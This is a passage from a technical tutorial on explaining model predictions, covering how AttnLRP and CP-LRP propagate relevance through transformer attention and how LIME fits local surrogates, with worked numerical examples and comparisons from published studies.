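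The product rule first divides the relevance among the terms of the sum, which gives 1.6 and 1.4. It then splits each term equally between its two factors. The attention weights receive 0.8 and 0.7, and so do the values, for a total of 3. In general,

$$R_{A_{ji}}=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2O_{jp}+\epsilon}R_{jp},$$

where $p$ runs over the entries of the value list. The rule for $V_{ip}$ is the same except that it sums over $j$. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero.

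Next, the relevance of the attention weights passes back through softmax:

$$R_{Z_i}=Z_i\Big(R_{A_i}-A_i\sum_{i'}R_{A_{i'}}\Big).$$

The first match score receives $1.39\times(0.8-0.8\times1.5)\approx-0.55$. This is negative because the first token's value of 2 is below the average of 3, so attending to it more would lower the output. The second match score is zero, so it receives no relevance. Each match score is a product of a query and a key, so the product rule applies again and gives −0.28 each to the query and the key behind the first score. The epsilon rule then carries the relevance of queries, keys and values back to the tokens' lists.

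AttnLRP treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues justify this with a Taylor expansion around zero. Ali and colleagues had already used the same simplification.

Under the softmax rule, relevances can change even when the network's output does not. In the example, adding 1 to both match scores leaves the attention weights and everything computed afterwards unchanged, but the relevances change from −0.55 and 0 to about −0.95 and 0.40. A bias in the keys can cause this kind of shift, since it adds the same amount to every match score for a given query.

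### Whether AttnLRP conserves relevance

Later papers disagree about whether AttnLRP conserves relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) states that AttnLRP's rules conserve relevance locally, while *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that AttnLRP relaxes strict conservation.

According to the original paper, the product and normalisation rules conserve relevance, apart from the tiny amount that epsilon absorbs, but the softmax rule does not. In the example, 1.5 units of relevance arrive at the attention weights and −0.55 leave through the match scores, so the hidden bias absorbs 2.05. Biases in the ordinary layers absorb some too. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this technically violates conservation, but they count the bias as an extra neuron, as Bach and colleagues did, and so regard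 its relevance as preserved. Even so, the token scores in a heatmap generally don't add up to the logit.

Achtibat and colleagues accepted this because the strict alternatives were unstable. They gave LLaMA 2-7B, an open language model from Meta, a passage about Mount Everest and asked how high the 1922 expedition had climbed. They explained the digit "3" that the model produced after "8,". With AttnLRP, the scores lay between −4 and 4. When they instead spread the softmax bias evenly over the match scores, or passed relevance through softmax unchanged, the scores reached about $10^{15}$ and the map looked like random noise. The cause is visible in the two-token example, where passing relevance through unchanged would give 0.7 to a match score of zero, and the next step back would divide by that zero.

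A difference between the sum of the token scores and the logit is therefore not a sign of a bug in AttnLRP code. A more useful check is to compare the total relevance before and after each product and each normalisation layer, where the two totals should match.

### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues had proposed a simpler method two years earlier, which later papers call CP-LRP (CP stands for "conservative propagation"). It treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, so attention becomes an ordinary weighted sum of the values. All the relevance goes to the values and none to the queries or keys.

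| Method | Values of the two tokens | Match scores of the two tokens | Absorbed by the softmax bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.8 and 0.7 | −0.55 and 0 | 2.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.6 and 1.4 | none | 0 |

CP-LRP is very easy to program. The programmer blocks gradients through the attention weights and the normalisation divisor, then computes gradient times input as usual. The drawback is that the explanation covers what a token contributed once the model attended to it, but not why the model attended to it.

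Achtibat and colleagues compared the two methods by deleting tokens from most to least relevant, then from least to most relevant, and measuring the gap between the two resulting curves of the model's logit. A larger gap means that the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones. On LLaMA 2-7B, the gap was 2.50 for AttnLRP and 1.72 for the other method on film reviews, and 10.93 and 7.85 for predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. They also checked how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question. For Mixtral 8x7b, it did so 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with the other method, but for Flan-T5-XL the rates were 94% and 91%.

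Much of the Mixtral gap comes from layers other than attention. Switching only the attention layers to AttnLRP's rules raised the rate from 50% to 70%. The rest of the gap came from feed-forward layers that multiply two computed quantities, and from the layers that route each token to different parts of the network. Ali and colleagues had not discussed such layers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by holding one factor constant. The Mixtral comparison is therefore partly with a baseline they designed. Implementations of CP-LRP also differ in other ways. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions used LRP rules only in the attention blocks, not in the feed-forward ones.

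In image transformers, the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP matters less than the rule used for the convolutional and linear layers outside attention. On the deletion test for one such network, ViT-B-16, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule throughout and 6.06 with the gamma rule in those layers, close to AttnLRP's 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues saw no comparable noise in language models and used the epsilon rule there.

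AttnLRP also gives relevance scores for hidden neurons. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the small language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and the scores identified a neuron that responds to text about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched that neuron off and strongly amplified another associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store. This confirms that the neurons influence the output, but because both were changed at once, it doesn't measure how much the first contributed to the prediction of "Arctic".

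### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need a separate signal for position. Some add a vector representing the position to each token's embedding. Many recent models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP rules gave this signal no relevance of its own.

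Where the model adds the position to the embedding, the method divides the relevance in proportion to the two terms, as the epsilon rule does for any sum. For rotary encoding, it treats the rotation as a factor in a product and assigns the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query or key. It does this in every layer and then adds up the positive scores for each token.

On LLaMA 3-8B answering multiple-choice questions, adding position scores to AttnLRP improved one perturbation measure from 0.365 to 0.377 and lowered an error measure from 66.4 to 61.3. For next-word prediction, the first measure rose only from 0.559 to 0.562. On a smaller model, Tiny-LLaMA, the combined method did slightly worse than AttnLRP on one of the four measures. The paper reports a 51% improvement for the combined method on Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure matches the variant that used position scores alone. The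 combined method improved the same measure by 39%.

Position scores alone did about as well as AttnLRP in many of these tests. The rule for rotary encoding gives the rotation a fixed half of the relevance that reached the query and key, so these scores depend on the word at each position as well as on the position itself. Their good results therefore don't show that the models relied heavily on word order, and may partly reflect the extra weight that the method gives to queries and keys. Adding up only positive scores also removes evidence against the output, and the final token scores no longer sum to the output even if the rules conserve relevance.

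### Where LRP and leave-one-out disagree

Leave-one-out tests a token's effect directly by removing the token, running the model again and recording how far the logit falls. You et al. examined how well transformer LRP approximates this result and attributed the mismatch to two of LRP's rules.

One is the equal split of products. Suppose a network computes $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that the output is 24. If it multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, repeated halving gives scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, and removing any one input costs the full 24 either way. (Treating the whole thing as one product of three factors would give 8 each.)

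To test this on a trained network, You and colleagues built a small digit classifier with attention but no softmax, which allows the multiplications to run in either order. The two versions shared their weights and gave the same outputs. Their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. A standard transformer has a softmax between the two products, so they cannot be regrouped, but the result still shows that the scores depend partly on how the calculation is arranged.

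The other suspected cause is the softmax rule. You et al. argue that it spreads relevance over tokens when attention is uniform by default, and that its straight-line approximation fails when removing a token would change the match scores a lot. They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which skips softmax, on BERT, an older language model with 12 layers. The average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP on short film-review sentences, and 0.25 and 0.26 on full-length reviews. Applying CP-LRP to one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers. But CP-LRP also drops the equal split between attention weights and values, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

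Agreement with leave-one-out also doesn't settle which explanation is better. In a deletion test by You et al. on full-length reviews, both LRP methods ranked the words better than leave-one-out did, with a gap of 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP, against 3.14 for leave-one-out. A long review may call a film dull in five places. Removing any one of these remarks changes the output little, so leave-one-out gives each a low score, even though together they decide the output.

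### Rules for operations instead of architectures

Most LRP software attaches rules to whole modules, such as an attention layer, so each new architecture needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which instead attaches rules to elementary operations like addition and matrix multiplication. Deep-learning libraries already record these operations in a graph to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward.

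The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For example, the gradient of $a+b$ is 1 for both terms, so the library doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division by creating a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones. Then it divides the relevance.

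With rules for 47 operations, the program covered 31,440 of 31,465 graph nodes in 15 models for text, images and audio, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. A node counts as covered if a rule exists for it, even if the rule is a poor one. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the terms. If a network adds 3 and −1, the −1 gets a quarter of the relevance, whereas the basic rule would give it minus a half. Transformers add each layer's output to its input, so this choice can affect every layer.

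The tests nevertheless show that the general program can match specialised ones. On an image transformer, it equalled AttnLRP's score of 1.46 in a deletion test. It processed 9.7 images a second to AttnLRP's 6.0, but used 1.6 GB of memory to AttnLRP's 0.96 GB. On reading-comprehension questions, the most relevant token was inside the correct answer 93.7% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. LXT, the AttnLRP software library, also offers an explicit but slower version of its rules, useful for checking a faster implementation.

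### Choosing the output to explain

With a language model, the user has to choose which generated token to explain. The backward pass starts at the position where the model predicted that token, with the token's logit as the relevance. At the bottom of the network, adding up the scores across each input token's embedding gives one number per token. For an answer of several tokens, Achtibat and colleagues add up the relevance maps for the individual tokens. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) also starts from the generated token's logit, but uses the relevance to steer the model as it generates text.

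Starting LRP from the chosen token's probability can leave almost no relevance to propagate. When the model is almost certain, this probability is close to 1, and the softmax rule gives the token's logit a relevance of roughly $x(R-1\times R)=0$. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that anyone who must explain probabilities should flatten them first, but they did not test this.

A single logit also contains evidence that favours many tokens at once. To find out why the model chose one token over another, one can explain the difference between their logits. Tan and colleagues use this to study failures of language models. If $h$ is the final list of numbers at the predicting position, and $w_t$ and $w_c$ are the output weights of the chosen token and the alternative, the target is

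$$\ell_t-\ell_c=h\cdot(w_t-w_c).$$

Let $h=(2,1)$, $w_t=(3,1)$ and $w_c=(3,-1)$. The logits are 7 and 5. The first neuron contributes 6 of the 7, so an ordinary explanation would assign it most of the relevance. But it also contributes 6 to the alternative's logit, so the difference of 2 comes entirely from the second neuron. Explaining this difference still takes only one backward pass.

The result depends on which alternative token is chosen. Tan and colleagues use the highest-ranked alternative that leads to a correct answer when it replaces the wrong token. They also require a logit difference above 1, because changes in numerical precision alone can shift it by about 0.5. On each of four benchmarks, they found pairs that met these conditions for between 17% and 41% of the failures.

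### Large scores on the start token

Many models place a start-of-sequence token before the text, and this token can receive a very large relevance score. One likely reason is that a layer's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when nothing in the text is useful, the weight has to go somewhere, and the start token is always there. In the Everest example, CP-LRP assigned strong relevance to the start token, while AttnLRP assigned the most relevance to the correct digit.

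The start token's relevance score is a real part of the calculation, but it carries little information about the prompt because the token is always the same. It makes sense to report this score separately and set the heatmap's colour scale from the remaining tokens. Dropping the score and rescaling the rest to add up to the logit would overstate the evidence in the text. Contrasting two candidate tokens also helps, because any equal contribution the start token makes to both cancels out. Removing the start token and rerunning the model is a poor check if the training text always included it.

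### One backward pass or many queries

LRP's main practical advantage for long texts is that the number of passes it needs does not grow with the number of input tokens. Achtibat and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass when LRP is used with checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing some activations. Leave-one-out needs a forward pass for every token. The prompts in one of Tan and colleagues' benchmarks average 12,374 tokens, so a leave-one-out explanation for a prompt of average length would take over 12,000 forward passes.

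The saving applies to each output separately. One backward pass can produce a combined relevance map for a whole answer, but separate maps for 300 generated tokens require propagating relevance back from each token's output.

Query methods use less memory than LRP because they need no more than an ordinary run of the model. On four 40 GB GPUs, Achtibat and colleagues could apply a perturbation method to LLaMA 2-70B at its full context length of 4,096 tokens, whereas LRP ran out of memory at shorter lengths, even with checkpointing.

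## Computing a LIME explanation

LIME fits its surrogate to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input, so the mathematics is ordinary regression. Most potential problems come from choosing what to alter, what to replace it with and how heavily to weight each altered copy.

### The objective and the procedure

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input $x$ as the surrogate $g$ that minimises a sum of two terms:

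$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the model and $G$ is a family of simple models, usually linear ones. The term $\mathcal L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$. The term $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity, without which the surrogate could use hundreds of features and nobody could read it. The misfit is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

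Each $z$ is an altered copy of the input, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the original $z$ still contains. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast it shrinks, so a small width gives substantial weight only to the closest copies.

The program then goes through these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or image patches.
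2. Make several thousand copies, switching parts off at random in each.
3. Query the model on every copy and record one number, usually the probability of the class to explain.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a sparse linear surrogate that predicts the recorded numbers from the ones and zeros.
6. Read off the coefficients. A positive one means that the part's presence tended to raise the output.

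In step 5, Ribeiro and colleagues first run Lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets weak ones to exactly zero. They keep the $K$ parts that Lasso selects, then compute their coefficients by least squares. The public LIME software can skip the selection and use ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing any.

The running time depends almost entirely on the model. On a laptop in 2016, 5,000 queries to a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds, while explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

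### Text, images and tables

In text, the parts are the distinct words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, explain that the public software makes 5,000 copies of the text by default. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many distinct words to remove, then which ones, and deletes every occurrence of each. If "good" appears ten times in a review, all ten are deleted together, so the explanation cannot show which "good" mattered.

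For images, the parts are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, report that the software makes 1,000 copies of the image by default. In each copy, it keeps each superpixel with probability one half and otherwise fills it with its average colour. Users usually see only the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, so they don't see evidence against the label unless they ask for it.

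Tabular data needs extra steps because a number such as a person's age can't simply be switched off. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the default method in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The software divides each numerical feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. For every copy, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from it. A feature counts as present if its new value falls in the same bin as the original. The coefficient therefore applies to a condition such as "age between 38 and 51", not to age itself. Two people who share a bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different scores. A tiny change that moves one feature into another bin can produce a quite different explanation.

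### The two-input network again

The small network from the LRP calculation, $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-0.5x_2)$ at $(1,2)$, has only two inputs to switch off, so we can use all four possible copies instead of sampling at random. With zero as the baseline, the output is 4 with both inputs present, 3 with only $x_1$, 2 with only $x_2$ and 0 with neither.

Suppose all four copies count equally. Adding $x_1$ raises the output by 3 when $x_2$ is absent and by 2 when it is present, and the surrogate's coefficient is the average, 2.5. Adding $x_2$ raises the output by 2 or by 1, which gives 1.5. The surrogate is

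$$g(z')=0.25+2.5z'_1+1.5z'_2,$$

and it misses each of the four outputs by 0.25.

Now suppose each copy is weighted by its closeness to the original. The original gets weight 1, each copy with one input missing gets 0.5, and the empty copy gets 0.1. The best fit becomes $0.67+2.2z'_1+1.2z'_2$. Its largest error is now 0.67, at the empty copy, which has the smallest weight. As that weight falls to zero, the scores approach $(2,1)$, the amounts by which the output drops when each input is removed separately.

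All these scores describe the same four numbers, which also fit an exact formula:

$$f=3z'_1+2z'_2-z'_1z'_2.$$

The last term, which subtracts 1 only when both inputs are present, comes from the ReLU in the second hidden neuron. A linear surrogate cannot include a joint term, so the 1 must be subtracted from the individual scores. LRP never computes these four outputs, but its scores can be described in the same way.

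| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Deducted from 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 3 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| LRP, positive contributions | 2 | 2 | 1 and 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, weights 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Removing one input at a time | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

The deduction depends on both inputs together, and nothing in the network assigns it to either one. "The importance of $x_1$" therefore has no single value until someone specifies the comparison: a small change to the input, its removal while everything else stays, or its average effect across many partial inputs. LIME also has no conservation requirement. The scores $(2.2,1.2)$ add up to 3.4, and the intercept makes up most of the difference from 4.

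### Dividing the input and hiding its parts

LIME divides the input into parts before it queries the model, and this division can change the scores even though the model stays the same. Garreau and Mardaoui tested LIME on a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When one superpixel contained the whole shape, it got a coefficient of about 1. When the shape was spread over $p$ superpixels, each got about $1/2^{p-1}$. With four superpixels that is 0.125 each, or 0.5 in total, even though the shape completely determines the output. The detector outputs 1 only if all four superpixels are intact, and most copies are missing at least one, so no single superpixel seems to make much difference. A coarse division has the opposite problem, since a superpixel that contains both a husky's paws and the snow under them receives one score, and nobody can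 tell which of the two is responsible for it.

When LIME switches off a patch of even white snow by filling it with its own average colour, the patch still looks like snow. The model's output hardly changes, so the patch scores close to zero, however much the model relies on it. Garreau and Mardaoui derive this weakness from their formula for the coefficients. Filling with black instead avoids the problem for snow but creates it for black patches. The two-input network gives an extreme case if the baseline is 1 for both inputs instead of 0. Switching off $x_1$ then replaces 1 by 1, and the scores become $(0,0.5)$.

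Hiding regions also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A network trained on photographs has never had to classify one with half its patches flat grey, so training did not directly constrain its output for such images. The grey edges may resemble the edges of some other object. The output may fall because the patch hides evidence or because the patch itself is unfamiliar, and the regression cannot separate these causes. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured how far LIME's copies of ImageNet photographs lie from the originals. With each image treated as a list of numbers, the typical distance was about 0.7 times the length of the original, roughly the distance produced by turning half of its pixels black. Weighting close copies more heavily does not help much if the sample contains hardly any.

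Text and tables have the same problem in other forms. Deleting words leaves fragments that no reviewer would write. Tabular LIME samples each feature separately, and Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the sample therefore doesn't preserve correlations in the training data. A table of patients can yield an eight-year-old with two grown children, and the model's prediction for that child counts towards the explanation of a real patient. Someone can also exploit the difference between real and altered inputs. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) cites work by Slack and others, who wrapped a biased model in code that made its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. This worked because altered inputs are easy to recognise.

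Filling gaps with realistic content reduces the problem but changes what the coefficient means. If a program replaces snow with plausible grass, the coefficient measures the effect of snow compared with grass, and another replacement would give a different value.

### How the width can erase a feature

For simple models, mathematicians can work out what LIME converges to as the number of copies grows. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that when the model is linear, each coefficient of a slightly simplified tabular LIME is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, but the factor of proportionality differs between features. A feature that the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. For the model $10x_1-10x_2$, in which the two features matter equally per unit, the coefficients at one test input were about 11.4 and −4.1.

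That factor can also be zero. With the same model and input, both $x_1$ and $x_2$ appeared in the explanation at a kernel width of 1, but only $x_1$ appeared at 0.53.

To see how this happens, take a feature whose values follow a standard bell curve around 0, and an input with the value 0.5. Its bin runs from 0 to about 0.67. LIME's coefficient compares the model's weighted average output for copies inside the bin with that for copies outside. The weights pull the centre of the sample from 0 towards 0.5, and a narrower kernel pulls harder. At a width of about 0.69 the centre lies at 0.34, exactly in the middle of the bin. Copies inside the bin then average 0.34. Those outside, some above and some below, also average 0.34. A linear model gives both groups the same average output, so the coefficient is zero however steep the slope. In general this happens when

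$$\nu^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{2\xi-q_--q_+}{q_-+q_+-2\mu},$$

provided the right-hand side is positive. Here $\nu$ is the kernel width, $\xi$ the feature's value, $q_-$ and $q_+$ the edges of its bin, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and spread of the sampled values.

*Explaining the Explainer* measures closeness by the actual distance between inputs, while the public software only counts how many features have left their original bins. In their later paper, Garreau and von Luxburg show that with the software's default, changing the kernel width cannot remove a linear model's feature from the explanation, but changing the number of bins can. Under this default, the feature's coefficient is its slope times the difference between the average value in the input's own bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. If a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10, four bins have centres at −7.5, −2.5, 2.5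 and 7.5. An input value of 1 lies in the third bin, so the difference is about 3.3. With five bins, the value lies in the middle one, centred at 0, and the other four centres also average 0, so the coefficient is 0.

For nonlinear models, the width also matters under the default. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a model trained on wine data and found a coefficient that changed sign as the width varied, so the same measurement could count for or against the prediction. As the width approaches zero, so do all the coefficients. They advise large widths and consider the tabular default, which grows with the square root of the number of features, satisfactory. Mardaoui and Garreau are less satisfied with the default for text. In one review, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, close to the default of 0.25, and they know of no principled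 way to choose the width. Gaudel (2022), in *s-LIME*, saw the same sensitivity in a random forest on wine data. A width of 0.1 gave coefficients of zero, and moving from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features.

### What a linear surrogate cannot express

A film-review classifier might give "not bad" an 80% chance of being positive, "bad" alone 10%, "not" alone 40% and an empty text 50%. If LIME weights these four texts equally, it gives "not" a score of 0.3 and "bad" a score of 0. But "bad" lowers the output by 0.4 on its own and raises it by 0.4 after "not", and these effects cancel in the average. More samples would not help, because the error comes from the surrogate's linear form.

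A surrogate that works with the presence or absence of parts cannot capture some features. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so hiding patches reveals little about its effect.

A linear fit can also mix different regimes of a model. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider a model that uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_6$ is zero or negative and switches to $x_3$ and $x_4$ when $x_6$ is positive. When LIME explains an input with negative $x_6$, it varies $x_6$ along with everything else, so some of its copies cross into the other regime, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ can receive credit. Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a basic failure that exact computation would not fix. The proof that LIME ignores unused features still holds, because it covers features the model uses nowhere. Whether the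 credit is wrong depends on the purpose of the explanation, because $x_3$ is irrelevant to the formula that produced this output but would matter to someone asking what happens after a larger change.

More flexible surrogates can capture some of these effects. A decision tree could represent "not bad" with two splits, but the user then has to read a tree instead of a short list of scores, and a deep tree is no easier to read than the model it approximates.

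### How much the scores vary from run to run

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make the method fairly robust to this noise, but it proved less robust in later measurements.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained one prediction of a random forest on breast-cancer data 100 times, with 1,000 copies per run and five features in each explanation. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order changed. This instability comes partly from the Lasso step. When two features are almost equally useful, small random differences in the sample decide which one enters, and that choice affects which features enter next.

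For images, Tan, Tian and Li compared explanations from ten random seeds on a ResNet18 network. They measured agreement by the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels shared by two top-20 lists divided by the number in either list. At a width of 0.25, the index was only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 copies, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 top superpixels.

They attribute this to almost all the copies having negligible weight. Under the kernel in their analysis, a copy of a 20-patch image with half its patches hidden gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and even a copy with one hidden patch gets only about $10^{-7}$. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and pushes the scores towards zero, where noise determines their order. In the two-input network, equal weights of 0.01 and a ridge penalty of 1 on the two coefficients likewise shrink the scores from $(2.5,1.5)$ to about $(0.025,0.015)$.

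However, Garreau and Mardaoui describe a different default for images, which measures closeness by the angle between the lists of ones and zeros. At the same width of 0.25, that kernel gives the half-hidden copy a weight of about 0.5. The instability figure of 0.4 therefore may not apply to every installation of LIME. The effect of a given width depends on the distance measure used with it.

Sampling noise falls with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many queries. Proofs show that the scores converge as the number of copies grows, but the guarantees are too weak to set a sample size. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound contains the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $6\times10^{27}$ at $\nu=0.25$. Real runs can converge with far fewer copies, so the practical test is to repeat the run and see whether the scores change.

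### Stabilised variants and their costs

S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, chooses the number of copies automatically. Each time Lasso is about to add a feature, the program tests whether the leading candidate would probably still lead in a fresh sample. If its lead is only half as large as the test requires, the program quadruples the sample and starts again. This buys repeatability with extra queries. When two features really are equally important, no sample is large enough, so the program needs an upper limit. (Gaudel's *s-LIME*, despite the name, is a separate method.)

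BayLIME replaces the ordinary regression with a Bayesian one, which combines the sampled data with a prior estimate of each coefficient. If the prior estimate is 1, weighted as heavily as 100 copies, and 300 new copies give an estimate of 2, the combined estimate is 1.75. Because the prior is the same in every run, it reduces the noise. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, say BayLIME improves consistency and fidelity but warn that an incorrect prior introduces bias. Averaging over more runs would not remove that bias, because every run contains it.

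GLIME moves the weighting into the sampling. One version draws mostly close copies and counts them equally, whereas LIME makes many distant copies and gives them almost no weight. In the limit, both methods give the same answer, and Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 copies. That stability is hard to interpret at the narrowest width, $\sigma=0.25$. Their formula keeps each patch with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which is about 0.9999999 at that width, so nearly all of the 400 copies would be the unaltered photograph. Runs that contain no alterations agree with each other regardless of how the model works. At $\sigma=1$ the formula keeps about 73% of patches, and faster convergence there is more useful.

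Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds small random noise to the features and needs no baseline. Its samples stay close to the input, but its scores describe only sensitivity to slight changes. Someone who wants to know what would happen without the snow still has to choose something to replace it.

Two recent variants change the surrogate's training data or its form. One of them, *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025), fits the surrogate to points near the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one class to another. Starting from points near the input, it searches for a small change that flips the prediction, then for a small change that flips it back. The resulting pairs lie just on either side of the boundary, and a linear classifier fitted to them gives the scores. Across six datasets and three kinds of network, ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of 18 set-ups and the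 best stability in 12, against competitors that included LIME and GLIME. Each pair takes two searches, and some of the search methods use the network's gradients, which a company may not expose. If the input lies far from the boundary, the explanation also describes the model's behaviour some distance from the input.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos keep LIME's sampling but replace the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, whose splits are gradual rather than yes-or-no so that gradient descent can adjust them together. They report better fidelity than traditional surrogates on several tabular datasets, but the method takes more computation. The gain is plausible for models with strong interactions. Fidelity scores don't measure whether people find the tree's gradual splits easier to follow than a linear fit of known, moderate quality.

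### Explaining the effect of a prompt

A user can apply LIME to a language model behind a paid interface, but the model returns text and LIME's regression requires a number. If the interface provides probabilities, the user can use the probability of the original answer. Otherwise, the user has to measure how much the answer changed.

Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, takes the second approach with a method called gSMILE. The method removes or changes words in the prompt, collects the new outputs and measures their distance from the original output with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. It then fits a linear regression, weighting each altered prompt by its similarity to the original, and displays the coefficients as a heatmap over the prompt. Dehghani applied gSMILE to GPT-3.5, LLaMA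 3.1 and Claude 3.5, all since superseded, and to image editors that follow instructions such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing".

A coefficient from such a regression shows how strongly a word affects the output, but not in what way. If removing "briefly" makes an answer longer and removing "French" changes its language, both words may get high scores for different reasons. Explaining the probability of one chosen answer avoids this, but ignores all the other ways the text could change.

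Prompt length is a harder limit. Dehghani's test prompt "What is the meaning of life?" has six words and so only 64 on-off combinations, and the 30 or 60 altered prompts in these experiments cover a large part of them. A 1,000-word prompt has 1,000 coefficients to estimate, and 60 answers cannot determine them without strong assumptions. Using sentences or whole documents as the parts, instead of words, reduces the coefficients to a manageable number. Larger parts often suit the purpose anyway, for instance to find out which of eight retrieved documents led to a claim.

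Generation also adds noise because many systems choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Sending the unaltered prompt ten or twenty times shows how much the distance varies when nothing has changed. Differences smaller than this variation are not evidence of any word's influence.

### Checks to run on every explanation

The quickest check is to repeat the explanation with about ten random seeds and the same settings. If each run gives a short list of top features, the Jaccard index measures how much the lists overlap. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos instead average the cosine similarity between the runs' coefficients, which is 1 when the coefficients keep the same proportions. A few large coefficients can keep this average high even when the smaller ones change order, so it helps to also report each coefficient's range across the runs. If that range includes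 zero, the explanation should not state the coefficient's sign.

Văduva and colleagues test a different kind of stability by adding slight noise to the input, such as changing a customer's reported income by a few per cent, and measuring how much the explanation changes. Their index gives the most weight to the most important features. A low value may reflect a real difference in the model's behaviour between the two inputs, whereas differences between runs with different random seeds can come only from the sampling.

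The next step is to halve and double the kernel width and, for tables, to change the number of bins. Features that keep their sign and rough rank across these settings are safer to report than those that appear at only one. Agreement between seeds can't replace this check, because a large sample can give a cancelled feature the same score of zero with every seed. The baseline should be varied too, and if grey and blurred patches give different maps, the report should include both.

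Finally, report how well the surrogate fits. The usual measure is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\pi_i\,(f(z_i)-g(z'_i))^2}{\sum_i\pi_i\,(f(z_i)-\bar f)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than a constant. Both fits to the two-input network reach about 0.97. The "not bad" example reaches only 0.36, which is the warning that its score of zero for "bad" lacks. It is best to compute $R^2$ on fresh copies, because a surrogate with many coefficients can fit the noise in its own sample. Tan and colleagues found values close to zero for LIME on images at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and a heatmap drawn from such a fit looks as definite as any other. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested in the original paper that users should see an estimate of this kind next to the explanation.

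## Finding and removing cues a model should not use

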